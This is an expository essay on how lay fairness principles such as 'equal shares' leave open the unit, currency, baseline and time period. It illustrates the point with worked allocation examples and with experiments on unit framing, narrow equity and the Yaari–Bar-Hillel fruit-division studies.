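# Equal in what, and between whom: the ambiguity of everyday fairness principles

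## What "equal shares" leaves open

A lay fairness principle is a short statement of how to divide something, made by someone without training in the theory of justice. Examples are "equal shares" and "give most to those who need it most". Such principles are good enough for families, clubs and workplaces, largely because the people involved already know what they are counting and who is taking part.

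An allocation rule is stricter than a principle because it is a procedure exact enough to compute, from stated facts, who gets how much. Someone, the specifier, has to turn the principle into a rule. This could be a court dividing an estate, an official drafting the terms of a relief fund, an engineer writing software that assigns hospital appointments, or an AI system that returns figures when asked to "split this fairly".

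Designers of AI systems have reasons to ask the public what is fair rather than take their rules straight from a theory of justice. The theories conflict, and nobody has the standing to choose among them for everyone else. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, start from the observation that no universal definition of fairness exists and that judgements of what is fair may vary with the context and the people concerned. Those people also have to live with the outcome, and if a rule offends their sense of fairness, they are likely to complain about it or work around it, however well grounded it is in theory. A designer who decides alone also builds private convictions into a system that may serve millions. But when asked, people usually give a lay principle, which the designer still has to turn into a rule.

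### Equality as a formula with blanks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "equal" as an incomplete predicate, a word that always raises a further question: equal in what respect? It credits the question to the political scientist Douglas Rae's *Equalities* (1981), though the worry is much older. Aristotle, in a passage quoted in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, already warned against overlooking "equality in what sort of things". Written out, a claim of equality looks like this:

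Q(i, T) − b(i) = Q(j, T) − b(j), for all units i and j

Shares are equal when, for any two units i and j, the measured quantity for i over period T, counted from baseline b, equals that for j. The word "equal" means only that the two amounts match. Whoever specifies the principle has to choose the units, the quantity and its measure, the period and the baseline.

- The letters i and j stand for the units of distribution, the entities whose shares one compares. They may be persons, households or groups.
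- Q is the currency, the quantity that the principle is meant to equalize: money, goods, welfare, chances. Philosophers have long argued over which it ought to be, and Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, is one entry in that debate.
- The baseline, b, is the point from which one measures. It can be zero, what each unit already holds, or what each unit claims.
- T is the assessment period, the stretch of time over which one adds up shares before comparing them.

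One complete way of filling in all four is a reading.

"Equal shares" doesn't specify what should be equal, which is easiest to see with food. In *Fair Distribution*, Moulin distinguishes how much a person eats from how well nourished that person is, on a scale from 0 (starvation) to 1 (needs fully met). A pregnant woman needs more food than an elderly man, so the same amount leaves her less well nourished. Suppose she needs 2,400 calories a day, he needs 2,000, and 3,300 are available. Dividing the food equally gives each of them 1,650 calories, which covers 69 percent of her needs and 83 percent of his. Nourishing them equally, at 75 percent of their needs, takes 1,800 calories for her and 1,500 for him.

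The word "all" in the formula also leaves open who should get a share. In *Policy Paradox*, Stone imagines bringing a chocolate cake to class and cutting it into equal slices for the students there. A student who skipped the previous class complains. So do students who never enrolled because the catalogue made the course sound dull, and then students around the world who would have applied to the university had they known about the cake. Stone calls their grievance "equal slices but unequal invitations". Cutting the cake equally doesn't resolve it, because they object to who was included.

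Exact notation exposes some of the ambiguity but does not remove it. Mendez and Kampik define equality over a set of agents and a set of resources. Each resource b has a worth u(b), the total worth of what an agent a receives is r(a) = Σ u(b), and the outcome is equal if r(a) = r(a′) for every pair of agents. Anyone applying this definition must list the agents and supply u, which makes the unit and the currency explicit. The other two choices, the baseline and the time period, are harder to spot. The sum covers only what agents receive in the outcome and ignores what they held before, which amounts to taking existing holdings as the baseline, and the definition does not mention time. The worth u also depends only on the resource, so a calorie counts the same for the pregnant woman as for the elderly man. Their framework allows other definitions, including one based on need, and this one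 is a valid reading of "equality" among many.

### One fund, five readings

Suppose a city has $1,200 to divide between two households and its residents want equal shares. Household A is one person with a monthly income of $500. Household B is four people with a combined monthly income of $1,600. The table gives five readings of "equal shares", all using a single month as the assessment period. The per-person rows assume that the members of household B share their money evenly.

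| Reading | Unit | Baseline | Arithmetic | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal award per household | household | existing income | 1,200 ÷ 2 = 600 | $600 | $600 |
| Equal award per person | person | existing income | 1,200 ÷ 5 = 240; 4 × 240 = 960 | $240 | $960 |
| Equal final household income | household | zero | (500 + 1,600 + 1,200) ÷ 2 = 1,650; 1,650 − 500 = 1,150; 1,650 − 1,600 = 50 | $1,150 | $50 |
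| Equal final income per person | person | zero | 3,300 ÷ 5 = 660; 660 − 500 = 160; 4 × 660 − 1,600 = 1,040 | $160 | $1,040 |
| Equal final income after the square-root scale | household | zero | 500 + 600 = 1,100; (1,600 + 600) ÷ 2 = 1,100 | $600 | $600 |

The last row changes the currency from plain money to money adjusted for household size. The adjustment divides each household's income by an equivalence scale, a number that allows households of different size and composition to be compared. Here the scale is the square root of the headcount, so it is 1 for A and 2 for B. If x is A's award, the rule requires 500 + x = (1,600 + 1,200 − x) ÷ 2, so x = 600.

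Household A's share ranges from $160 to $1,150, a sevenfold difference, and B's from $50 to $1,040, though a person could arrive at any row by sincerely applying "equal shares".

The way one blank is filled can raise or lower an award, depending on how the others are filled. If the unit is the household, moving the baseline from existing income to zero raises A's award from $600 to $1,150. If the unit is the person, the same move lowers A's award from $240 to $160. This happens because A is the poorer household ($500 against $1,600), but its one member is richer than anyone in B ($500 against $400 a head). So a resident who says that "equal" should mean "bring up whoever is behind" must also specify the unit before the city can tell whom to help.

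Two rows, the flat award per household and the square-root reading, give each household $600, but only by coincidence. They match only when B's income equals twice A's plus half the fund, which here is $1,000 + $600 = $1,600. If B's income were $1,900, the square-root reading would give A $700 and B $500, while the flat award would stay at $600 each. A specifier who tested a rule on the original case and found that residents approved of $600 each would not know which of the two readings they had approved.

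The choice of a month also matters. Because the award comes once and incomes recur, the city might just as reasonably compare a whole year's money, which is $6,000 for A and $19,200 for B. Household A is then $13,200 behind, eleven times what the fund contains, so the city gets closest to equal household incomes by giving A everything. Per person, though, A's member has $6,000 and B's members have $4,800 each, so the city gets closest to equality by giving B everything. Under the square-root reading, A also gets the full $1,200, so that reading no longer matches the flat award.

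### The same word, different rules

This ambiguity is easy to confuse with a more familiar dispute, in which people favour different principles. Moulin illustrates that dispute with an old story about four children and one flute. One child has far fewer toys than the rest (compensation), one worked hard to clean and repair the flute (reward), one has a father who owns it (prior right), and one plays it well (best use). Anyone who awards the flute must rank these claims. Much survey research deals with such rankings. *From Principles to Practice* (Gilgen and Zangger, 2025), for instance, studies how people weigh merit, need and equality when they allocate limited goods.

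People who disagree about the flute know that they disagree, but two residents who both say "equal shares" about the $1,200 may not realize they disagree until the payments arrive. A survey would count their answers as agreement.

The questionnaire experiment *Allocating health care resources* gives some idea of how large the hidden differences can be. Its participants, 56 percent of them law students and the rest mostly from economics and business, chose among ways of allocating care in sixteen situations. Some options matched equal resources for the patients, some equal gains in health, and some equal final states of health. In the formula, going from resources to health changes the currency, and going from gains to final states changes the baseline. Equal gains drew the most support in eleven situations, but equal resources became more attractive where the patients started out in more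 similar health. In six situations, left-wing participants leaned more towards equal gains and right-wing participants towards equal resources, though both groups could describe their choice as the equal one. Sex, age, income and field of study had no comprehensive influence. The evidence is indirect, since the participants picked allocations and the researchers matched these to principles, and a political gap in six of sixteen situations is not large.

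The line between the two kinds of dispute is not sharp. In Moulin's lifeboat case, there are too few seats for everyone aboard. Equal prior rights mean drawing lots, while compensation means that the weak take the seats and the strong swim. Moulin classes these under different principles, but the first equalizes chances of a seat and the second equalizes chances of survival. Mendez and Kampik prove that one can restate any equal outcome as an outcome in which all agents get exactly what they need, by defining everyone's need as whatever one arbitrarily chosen agent received. Nobody would defend this as an account of need, but it does suggest that the labels "equality" and "need" are not enough to sort disputes. A more practical test is whether the parties would give the same short answer before seeing any figures. If they would, they disagree about what the principle leaves open, such as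 what should be equal and between whom.

Rae and his colleagues wrote a book on how one idea of equality splits into several as it becomes policy. The main contrasts in their "grammar of equality" fit the blanks fairly well. The contrast between an equal policy and a policy that leads to equality concerns the baseline. A flat $600 treats A and B alike but leaves them with $1,100 and $2,200. Two other contrasts concern the currency. Treating people with different needs equally differs from serving them equally, as with the food, and where talents differ, equal opportunity does not give people equal prospects of success.

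Rae's remaining contrast is between equality across groups and equality among persons. Suppose group X has two members with 10 each and group Y has two members with 20 each. Giving 20 more to one member of X makes the group averages equal at 20, but doubles the gap between the richest and poorest person from 10 to 20. The way a task is laid out can change which kind of equality people apply. In the experiments for *A Desire for Equality Produces Inequality in Social Hierarchies*, participants divided a bonus either by rank or employee by employee, and dividing by rank produced more unequal pay when the higher rank had fewer members.

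In social psychology, Kjell Törnblom and Dan Jonsson made a similar distinction in 1985, dividing the equality principle into subrules of equality of treatment, of results and of opportunity. This distinction matters when interpreting surveys, including their own. In their *Distribution vs. Retribution* (1987), a sample of Swedish women considered equality just in every condition, for the allocation of bad outcomes as well as good ones, and considered allocation by contribution unjust in all but two. Support that broad gives a specifier good reason to equalize, but it doesn't show which subrule to use.

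The subrules also differ greatly in how much the specifier must supply. *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, a paper on data-driven decisions, defines equal treatment as giving every candidate the same amount of the good or, where the good is scarce and indivisible, holding a lottery in which each of n candidates has an X/n chance of getting one of X items. With 20 places and 100 applicants, each applicant has a one-in-five chance, and the specifier needs only a headcount. Equal outcomes require a definition of the relevant outcome, an estimate of what the good would do for each candidate (which may differ from one to the next), and a metric for the inequality that remains. If several allocations then tie, the specifier needs another rule to choose among them.

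Equality of opportunity may be the hardest of the subrules to pin down. Elford's *Equality of Opportunity* reports that the term covers so many ideas that some philosophers doubt it has a coherent core, and others want to drop it. The political philosopher Brian Barry thought the problem was limited to equality of opportunity. His review of Rae's book appeared in *The New Republic* with two words missing, so that it called the whole idea of equality a mess. Barry's letter of correction, *Two Cheers for Equality* (1982), explained that he had written "equality of opportunity" and that he regarded equality itself as "a reasonably straightforward idea". He has a point about the relation, since anybody can check whether two numbers match once someone has filled in the blanks. But the five readings of the $1,200 fund concern only cash and two households, not opportunity, and household A still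 cannot tell whether to expect $160 or $1,150.

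## People equalize the quantity they are shown

Experiments suggest that many people who say "equal shares" haven't settled on which quantity should be equal. They equalize whatever quantity the question mentions. When researchers restate the same problem in terms of another quantity, people choose a different division as the equal one.

The psychologists Richard Harris and Mark Joyce reported an early case in *What's Fair? It Depends on How You Phrase the Question* (1980). Their subjects settled accounts between business partners. Some divided the profits and others the expenses, and the two groups reached different "equal" answers. Suppose one partner sells $700 worth of goods, the other sells $500, and they share $600 of expenses. If each pays $300 of the expenses, their profits are $400 and $200. For each to make a $300 profit, the first has to pay $400 and the second $200. Because their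 sales differ, no division equalizes both expenses and profits.

David Messick, also a psychologist, published a paper on the subject with Schell in 1992. He regarded equality as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that people use because it is quick to apply and easy to defend. The rule doesn't specify what to equalize, so whoever decides which quantity to show people may end up making that choice for them.

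A partner might have a considered reason to equalize expenses but not profits, or the reverse. Later experiments removed that complication by keeping the outcomes fixed and varying only the unit of expression, the measure in which someone states an amount. A fine of €55,000 and a fine of 55 days' profit are the same fine to a company that makes €1,000 in profit a day. The unit of distribution is the company in both cases. The unit of expression needn't affect the currency either, since anyone who cares how much money each company loses can convert days into euros and reach the same verdict. But people who skip the conversion in effect use the unit of expression as their currency.

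### The same fines and bonuses in two units

That example comes from Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar (2022), in *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments*. They recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them about two Dutch chain stores that had evaded tax. Company A made a profit of €1,500 a day and Company B €1,000. Half the participants read that the government had fined A €75,000 and B €55,000. The other half read that it had fined A 50 days' profit and B 55 days' profit, which are the same amounts. Everyone then rated the fines on a scale from −50 (extremely unfair to A) through 0 (fair to both) to +50 (extremely unfair to B).

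Among the 171 participants who passed the memory and attention checks, the average rating was −4.9 for the fines in euros and +17.4 for the fines in days. On balance, the group shown euros leaned slightly towards thinking the government had wronged A, while the group shown days thought it had wronged B. The gap of 22.4 points between the two groups is large.

The reversal depends on the figures. A fine in days is the fine divided by the company's daily profit, so two companies with different profits can't pay equal fines in both units. A's fine is €75,000, or 50 days of profit. B's fine would equal it in days at €50,000 and in euros at €75,000. Any fine between those two sums is smaller than A's in euros but larger in days, and B's fine of €55,000 is in that range. At €40,000, B's fine would have been smaller in both units, and people who look only at the stated unit would have had no reason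 to change sides.

The next study used a bonus instead of fines and points instead of days. Two students, Brian and Max, work in a psychology experiment that pays Brian 50 cents a point and Max a dollar a point. A supervisor gives Brian a bonus of 25 points, worth $12.50, and Max a bonus of 15 points, worth $15. The 200 participants who judged these bonuses saw them either in dollars or in points. Those who saw dollars thought the bonuses were unfair to Brian (an average rating of 17.0 on his side of the scale), and those who saw points thought they were unfair to Max (7.5 on his side).

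Evers and colleagues then repeated the study with 813 people, half of whom read the bonus in one unit and then saw it converted into the other before rating it. Without the conversion, the two wordings produced ratings 21.0 points apart, again on opposite sides of zero. With it, the gap shrank to 7.8 points, and both groups rated the bonus as unfair to Brian, by 3.4 rating points if they had read it in points first and by 11.1 if they had read it in dollars first. The groups now agreed about who had the worse deal but still differed on how bad it was, even though they had the same information.

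The unit also affected the fines people set themselves, although setting an amount takes more thought than rating one and might make people more careful. In another version of the tax case, 401 participants learned the fine for the richer company (€75,000 or 50 days of profit) and chose the fine for the poorer one. Those who worked in days chose the equivalent of €45,463 on average, and those who worked in euros chose €58,646. After seeing both fines in the other unit, they could answer again. The averages moved closer, to €47,980 for days and €55,303 for euros, but the fine was still about 15 percent higher when people set it in euros.

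Neither group simply copied the number it was shown. Matching the richer company's fine in euros would have meant €75,000, and the average was far below that. Perhaps some people equalized euros while others allowed for the smaller company's profits, or perhaps many did a little of both. Some participants typed amounts that were off by a factor of about a thousand, apparently because they had mixed up euros and days, and the researchers moved extreme answers closer to the rest before computing these averages. They had not planned this adjustment in advance, but excluding the extreme answers instead gave the same pattern.

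When 229 participants divided the bonus between Brian and Max, they gave Brian, who was paid less, 54.7 percent of the money if they were dividing $35 and 43.8 percent if they were dividing 40 points. An equal split of the points would have given him a third of the money.

### When the equal split costs the person making it

None of these participants had anything to gain from the division. To test whether people would be more careful with money at stake, Evers and colleagues had 200 pairs of people on a university campus play cornhole, a game in which players throw small bags through a hole in a board. A coin flip decided which player would earn 25 cents per point and which would earn 50 cents. Nearly all the pairs scored enough to win a bonus, and the lower-paid player divided it, either as $5 or as 14 points.

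Splitting the points seven and seven gives the lower-paid player $1.75 and the partner $3.50. A selfish player would avoid that split, and so would a player who wanted equal money, since that requires keeping about nine points and giving the partner five. Yet players who divided points kept 36.9 percent of the bonus's cash value on average, compared with 56.9 percent for players who divided dollars. After a research assistant converted their choices into the other unit, the averages were 42.2 and 55.8 percent. One man who had split the points evenly saw the dollar amounts and said he realized he was giving himself too little, but that "it just feels so wrong to not split the bonus evenly".

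Unlike the fines, this game lets players raise the pair's total earnings by giving points away. A player who gives up a point loses 25 cents and the partner gains 50, whereas a dollar given up is worth a dollar to the partner. Someone who wanted the pair to earn as much as possible would therefore give away points but would have no such reason to give away dollars. Evers and colleagues reply that players with this aim should have given away at least as many points once they saw the conversion, but the gap between the groups narrowed. This makes it unlikely that a wish to maximize joint earnings explains most of the gap, though it could explain some of it. The rating studies are less open to this explanation because every participant judged the same fixed payments.

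### Equal tokens, unequal totals

Someone who decides how to divide something often controls only part of what people end up with. An employer, for instance, sets workers' wages but not what they own or earn elsewhere. In *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, the economists Exley and Kessler (2020) tested how people handle such cases in experiments with more than 3,300 subjects and 81,000 decisions.

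In the main version, 400 subjects acted as outside planners for pairs of other people. Each member of a pair held small tokens worth one cent and large tokens worth two cents. The planner had to take 80 cents from the pair, either 20 from the first person and 60 from the second, 40 from each, or 60 from the first and 20 from the second. The deduction was sometimes in small tokens and sometimes in large ones, but the effect on people's money was the same. Each planner faced every set of holdings twice, once with each kind of token.

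In the most informative cases, the two people start with the same amount of money but different mixes of tokens. The table shows one such case, with a deduction in small tokens.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start | 140 small, 70 large: $2.80 | 100 small, 90 large: $2.80 |
| After losing 40 small tokens each | 100 small, 70 large: $2.40 | 60 small, 90 large: $2.40 |
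| After losing 60 and 20 small tokens | 80 small, 70 large: $2.20 | 80 small, 90 large: $2.60 |

Taking 40 tokens from each person is the simplest choice and keeps the totals equal. In decisions of this kind, planners kept the totals equal 56 to 58 percent of the time. But 28 to 29 percent of the time they equalized the kind of token they were handling, as in the last row, which left two people who had started out level 40 cents apart. Exley and Kessler call this narrow equity, and they call equality in total money overall equity. Fifty-eight percent of planners chose narrow equity at least once in the four decisions of this type, so the pattern doesn't come from a small group of confused people.

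The same planner would also reverse a choice when the token changed. In another case, the second person started with 40 fewer small tokens than the first and the same number of large ones. Taking 60 cents from the first person and 20 from the second made their totals equal. When the deduction was in small tokens, this also equalized the small tokens, and planners chose it 66 percent of the time. When the deduction was in large tokens, it made the large tokens unequal, and planners chose it 47 percent of the time. Planners instead chose to deduct the same amount from each person, which kept the large tokens equal but left the 40-cent gap, 28 percent of the time with small tokens and 47 percent with large ones.

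How often people choose equality in one component (narrow equity) rather than equality in the total (overall equity) depends on which of the two an even deduction produces, since many people like to take the same from everybody. In the cases in the table, an even deduction equalized the totals, and people chose narrow equity 28 to 29 percent of the time and overall equity 56 to 58 percent. In the cases where an even deduction equalized the tokens at hand, they chose narrow equity 47 to 48 percent of the time and overall equity 45 to 46 percent. Exley and Kessler compare the two kinds of equity across these cases, first when neither resulted from an even deduction and then when both did. Narrow equity was about 63 percent as common as overall equity in the first comparison (28 to 29 against 45 to 46) and about 83 percent as common in the second (47 to 48 against 56 to 58).

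The effect appeared again when the tokens were worth five times as much, when subjects handed out tokens instead of taking them away, and when a subject's own payment was at stake. In the published version, *Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed*, Exley and Kessler (2024) also report it in more realistic settings, including tax policy and workers' pay.

Further experiments used money and time as the two components. Taking time from someone meant making that person do extra tasks, each of which was to count the zeros in a row of fifteen digits. Time and money have no fixed rate of exchange, so each subject first answered questions that showed how much money he or she considered equivalent to a given number of tasks. The researchers then used that rate to build the subject's options.

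Narrow equity also appeared here, and it was markedly stronger for time than for money. When the two people started out equal overall, by the subject's own exchange rate between time and money, 36 percent of decisions about time equalized time and made the totals unequal, while 19 percent of decisions about money equalized money and made the totals unequal. When an even deduction equalized the component being decided, the figures were 65 and 45 percent. Small and large tokens had shown no such difference, so the wording of the question is not the only cause, and people may care more about equal time than about equal money. The elicited exchange rates are noisy, though, and some of the difference may arise because people find it hard to add time to money. Exley and Kessler also asked 211 people about a married couple who work the same number of hours outside the home, and 83 percent said that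 the spouse who earns less should not have to do more housework.

### Confusion, inference or a rule of thumb

These results have three possible explanations, which have different implications for turning a lay principle into a rule. People may fail to convert between units. They may infer that whoever asked the question chose the unit for a good reason. Or they may apply a rule of thumb to whatever amount they are shown, even when they know how it converts.

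If the gap between wordings arose only because people fail to convert units, it should disappear once they see both units. Similarly, people misjudge fuel economy in miles per gallon but judge it well when the figures are given in gallons per mile. In the experiments of Evers and colleagues, the gap shrank each time but never disappeared.

| Task | Gap with one unit | Gap with both units | Share remaining |
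|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the bonuses of Brian and Max | 21.0 scale points | 7.8 scale points | 37% |
| Setting the second company's fine | €13,183 | €7,323 | 56% |
| Dividing a bonus between Brian and Max | 10.9 percentage points | 5.2 percentage points | 48% |
| Dividing one's own bonus after a game | about 20 percentage points | about 14 percentage points | 68% |

By this measure, missing conversions account for between a third and nearly two thirds of the effect. The last three rows may understate the share due to missing conversions, because the same people answered twice and some may have kept their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. Depending on the study, between 36 and 74 percent of participants changed nothing the second time, and in most of the studies the instructions had told them that this was fine. This problem doesn't affect the first row, where participants who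 saw both units gave only one rating. The share of the effect that remains is smallest in that row, though still over a third.

Exley and Kessler tested the same explanation, confusion, in another way. In one version they admitted only subjects who could correctly state the value of 50 small tokens, of 100 large tokens, and of a mixture of the two. These planners were still 9 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose an option when it equalized the tokens at hand than when it had the same effect on money without equalizing the tokens. Among those who also passed two attention checks, the effect was 18 to 21 points. If confusion had caused the results, the effect should have been weaker in this group. However, the test shows only that people could convert tokens to money, not that they did so in all 26 decisions.

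The second explanation, inference, is plausible for the tax case. Participants may have assumed that a government which states a fine in days of profit has decided that days are the right measure for the offence. Evers and colleagues introduced the points to test this explanation. A point in their experiment has no meaning except as a claim to money, yet the reversal was just as large. The token experiments are even harder to explain by inference. Both kinds of token turn into cash, and the planner sees the same holdings in both kinds, so the planner has no good reason to conclude that justice requires equal numbers of one-cent tokens in the first half of a session and of two-cent tokens in the second.

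Neither set of experiments rules out a weaker form of inference. People asked to "divide 40 points" may take the request itself as an instruction to treat the points as the thing to share. Such an inference would be hard to tell apart from a rule of thumb, since both lead people to equalize the amount named in the question.

The rule-of-thumb explanation fits more of the results than the other two. It accounts for the cornhole player who saw that his split was costing him money and kept to it anyway. Evers and colleagues compare such cases to what psychologists call acquiescence, in which people recognize that an intuition is wrong but still follow it. Exley and Kessler suggest a slightly different rule, that people apply their fairness principles to whatever they can easily control in the decision at hand. Laziness alone doesn't explain the results, because the easiest rule was to take the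 same from each person and ignore what they already held. In the cases in the token table, that rule would also have kept the totals equal, yet more than a quarter of choices equalized tokens instead.

Older experiments suggest that people do consider the value of what they divide. In a study the economists Andreoni and Miller published in 2002, people shared tokens with an anonymous recipient and gave more tokens when each was worth more to that recipient. Evers and colleagues note that those subjects were economics students, but they put more weight on the nature of the task. In their view, it tested generosity, whereas Brian and Max had worked for a bonus and the question was what each should fairly get. If they are right, the word "fair" itself may prompt people to look for matching numbers. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same people the same tokens with and without a mention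 of fairness.

### What this means for surveys of values

Many surveys of values ask people to divide something or to judge a division, and researchers then infer a principle from the answers. The experiments show that this is risky, because the quantity people seem to want equalized can come from the question itself. If a survey asks how many euros each of two companies should pay, and most respondents name similar sums, the result looks like support for equal fines in money. If the survey had asked for days of profit instead, the same respondents might have seemed to support fines in proportion to profit. Both findings would be accurate reports of the answers, and a specifier who wrote either one into a rule could claim that the public had chosen it.

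Asking people about the principle directly doesn't fully work either. At the end of the study in which participants set the second company's fine, Evers and colleagues asked them how fines of this kind should work. Sixty-one percent said that profits should count, even if companies then paid different amounts of money or lost different numbers of days. Yet the unit still affected the fines set by this group. People can sincerely hold a view about what a fine should depend on and still set different fines because of how the question is put. The survey alone doesn't settle whether a specifier should follow people's stated view or the fines they set.

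The unit can also affect how acceptable people find a policy. Evers and colleagues asked 311 people about a plan to punish extreme speeding in Luxembourg. One group read that every offender would spend six days in jail. A second read that offenders would pay 20 percent of a month's income, so someone who earns €2,000 a month would pay €400 and someone who earns €4,000 would pay €800. The third read about the same fine, with the explanation that it replaced six days in jail and equalled the wages an offender would have lost there. On an acceptability scale from −50 to +50, the jail term scored 10.3, the fine with the explanation 10.2, and the fine alone 1.1.

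This is the weakest of their results. The differences only just reach statistical significance, and the explanation gave participants a reason for the fine as well as the unit. Evers and colleagues concede that participants may have formed beliefs about how the government arrived at the fine. The study therefore supports an effect of the unit alone less well than it supports the claim that a rationale in terms of equal time makes income-based fines easier to accept.

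A survey designer can at least measure the problem by asking a random half of respondents the question in one unit and the rest in another. If both halves support the same division, the answer doesn't depend on which of those two units the question uses. If they don't, the difference shows how much of the apparent consensus came from the wording. Giving everyone both units can help clarify what they mean, but the evidence above suggests that at least a third of the gap would remain.

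It is uncertain how far the results apply to other populations and larger decisions. All the participants in Evers and colleagues' studies were American, and most worked online for small sums. The researchers expect people elsewhere to rely on the stated unit too, even where custom favours a larger share for whoever is worse off, but they had no data from other countries. Many people in the token experiments also did not rely only on the stated unit, since more than half of the choices in the table's cases kept the totals equal.

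Even so, a shift of this size could change the result of a close survey, and whoever writes the question chooses the unit. Evers and colleagues present their findings partly as a way to make punishments and rewards more acceptable to the public. A government that wants fines to rise with income could ask about days of pay, while an opposition that wants flat fines could ask about euros, and each might find that the public agrees with it.

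## Goods, welfare, needs and tastes

The same goods can benefit different people by different amounts, as with the pregnant woman and the elderly man who had to share food. This makes it harder to convert goods into benefits than to convert between a fine in euros and days of a company's profit, which only requires knowing the company's daily profit.

There are four main candidates for the currency in such cases. Resources are the things people receive, such as money, food or hours of care. Welfare is how well off people are by their own standards, whether that means enjoyment or getting what they want. The satisfaction of needs is narrower and covers only what people require to be healthy, fed and housed. Capabilities are what people are actually able to do, such as get across town or hold down a job.

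Suppose two people share $90, and one of them needs twice as much money as the other to get the same benefit. Dividing the money equally gives each person $45, while equalizing benefit gives $60 to the one who needs more and $30 to the other. The arithmetic is the same whether the extra money goes on a wheelchair or on champagne, but many people would accept the unequal split only for the wheelchair.

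Much of the philosophical debate about "equality of what" concerns cases like these two. In *The poverty of psychology*, the political philosopher Bertram (2017) lists welfare, resources, opportunity for welfare and "advantage" among the rival answers. He adds that nobody in his field thinks inequalities in money matter fundamentally, but that money is a useful proxy for what does.

The economist Amartya Sen used disability as an argument against equal resources. Someone who can't walk needs more money than others to get to work, so the same income leaves that person able to do less. Sen concluded that we should compare people's capabilities. He also rejected comparing welfare, because a cheerful disabled person may be as contented as anyone else and by that standard would have no claim to extra help.

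The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used expensive tastes to argue against equal welfare. If one person learns to love champagne while the others are happy with beer, equal welfare requires taking money from the beer drinkers to keep the champagne drinker as satisfied as they are. Dworkin preferred equal resources. He dealt with disability by asking how much insurance people would have bought against it if they had all faced the same risk with the same means.

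Arneson and the philosopher G. A. Cohen both wanted to compensate people for bad luck but not for their choices. Arneson proposed equal opportunity for welfare. Under this principle, someone who had the same chance of a satisfying life as the beer drinkers but deliberately cultivated a taste for champagne has no further claim on them. Cohen thought welfare alone was too narrow and proposed equal access to "advantage", which includes resources and welfare. He would also compensate people for expensive tastes they couldn't help acquiring.

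### Twelve grapefruits and twelve avocados

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) put problems of this kind to people with no training in the theory. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, typically aged 18 to 23, who had five minutes to answer one extra question at the end of their entrance examination.

In the basic version, Jones and Smith must share 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados. Jones gets 100 mg of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 mg from each grapefruit or avocado. Both men want the fruit only for the vitamin, "the more the better", and they can't trade afterwards.

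Giving each man half of each kind of fruit provides 600 mg each but wastes six avocados on Jones. If Smith gets all the avocados and Jones gets x grapefruits, their intakes are equal when 100x = 50(12 − x) + 600, so x = 8 and each man gets 800 mg. Giving Jones all the grapefruits produces the highest total, 1,800 mg, but Jones gets 1,200 mg of it and Smith 600 mg.

Of 163 respondents, 82 percent chose 800 mg each, 8 percent chose the even split of the fruit, and 2 percent gave Jones all the grapefruits. Most respondents were willing to give Smith 16 pieces of fruit and Jones eight if that left both men better off and equal in vitamins.

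The even split also gives equal vitamins in this version, so it doesn't fully distinguish equal fruit from equal vitamins. The two differ if Smith gets only 20 mg from each fruit. Splitting the fruit evenly then provides 600 mg for Jones and 240 mg for Smith, while giving Jones four grapefruits and Smith everything else provides 400 mg each. A new group of 146 people saw the 20 mg version. Again 82 percent chose equal vitamins, and 4 percent chose the even split. Jones's metabolism was the same as before, but the division most people chose gave him half as many grapefruits.

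Support for equalizing vitamins was limited in a third version, where Smith gets only 9.1 mg from each fruit. Equalizing then leaves Jones with two grapefruits and gives each man about 200 mg. Only 38 percent of 52 respondents chose this division. Another 27 percent gave each man six grapefruits and Smith all the avocados, which provides 600 mg for Jones and 164 mg for Smith. Compared with that division, equalizing vitamins gives Jones 400 mg less and Smith 36 mg more.

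Support for equal benefits also fell when Yaari and Bar-Hillel changed what was in the fruit but kept the same range of possible benefits. Each grapefruit now contains 100 mg of vitamin F and each avocado 100 mg of vitamin G. Jones needs F, but his body requires half a milligram of G to absorb each milligram of F. Smith needs only G. The men can still get 800 mg each if Jones receives eight grapefruits and four avocados and Smith receives eight avocados. If Jones receives all the grapefruits and each man receives six avocados, Jones gets 1,200 mg and Smith gets 600. Only 37 percent of 110 respondents chose 800 each, while 38 percent chose 1,200 and 600.

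Yaari and Bar-Hillel don't try to explain the change, but I suspect two things contributed to it.

The avocado is the only fruit both men can use, so giving each man six evenly splits the one thing they compete for. And 800 mg of one vitamin isn't obviously equal to 800 mg of another except in number.

### The same numbers as tastes and beliefs

In another version, the figures describe tastes. Jones loves grapefruit and will buy any number at up to $1.00 a pound, but he detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and will buy any number of either at up to $0.50 a pound. The two men are in the same income-tax bracket, so the difference in what they will pay doesn't simply reflect wealth.

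In a version about beliefs, Jones thinks that a grapefruit contains 100 mg of vitamin F and an avocado none, Smith thinks that each contains 50 mg, and nobody knows the true amounts. The table compares the answers with those for the basic version. It gives benefits in milligrams for needs, in cents for tastes (assuming each fruit weighs a pound), and, for beliefs, in the milligrams each man thinks he would get.

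| Jones gets | Smith gets | Benefit to Jones and Smith | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruits, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruits, 6 avocados | 600 and 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruits | 6 grapefruits, 12 avocados | 600 and 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruits | 4 grapefruits, 12 avocados | 800 and 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruits | 3 grapefruits, 12 avocados | 900 and 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
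| 12 grapefruits | 12 avocados | 1,200 and 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

When the question was about tastes, no division had majority support, and the most popular one gave Jones all the grapefruits. Support for equal benefits fell to 6 percent of 102 respondents when Smith liked the fruit so little that he would pay only $0.20 a pound. In the matching version about needs, where Smith's poor metabolism gave him only 20 mg from each fruit, equal benefits had 82 percent support.

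It is less clear whether they penalized him for it. As Smith's price fell from $0.50 to $0.20, the share of respondents who gave Jones all 12 grapefruits rose from 35 to 47 percent, but the share who gave him at least eight fell from 87 to 75 percent. The two versions also listed different options, so small shifts are hard to interpret.

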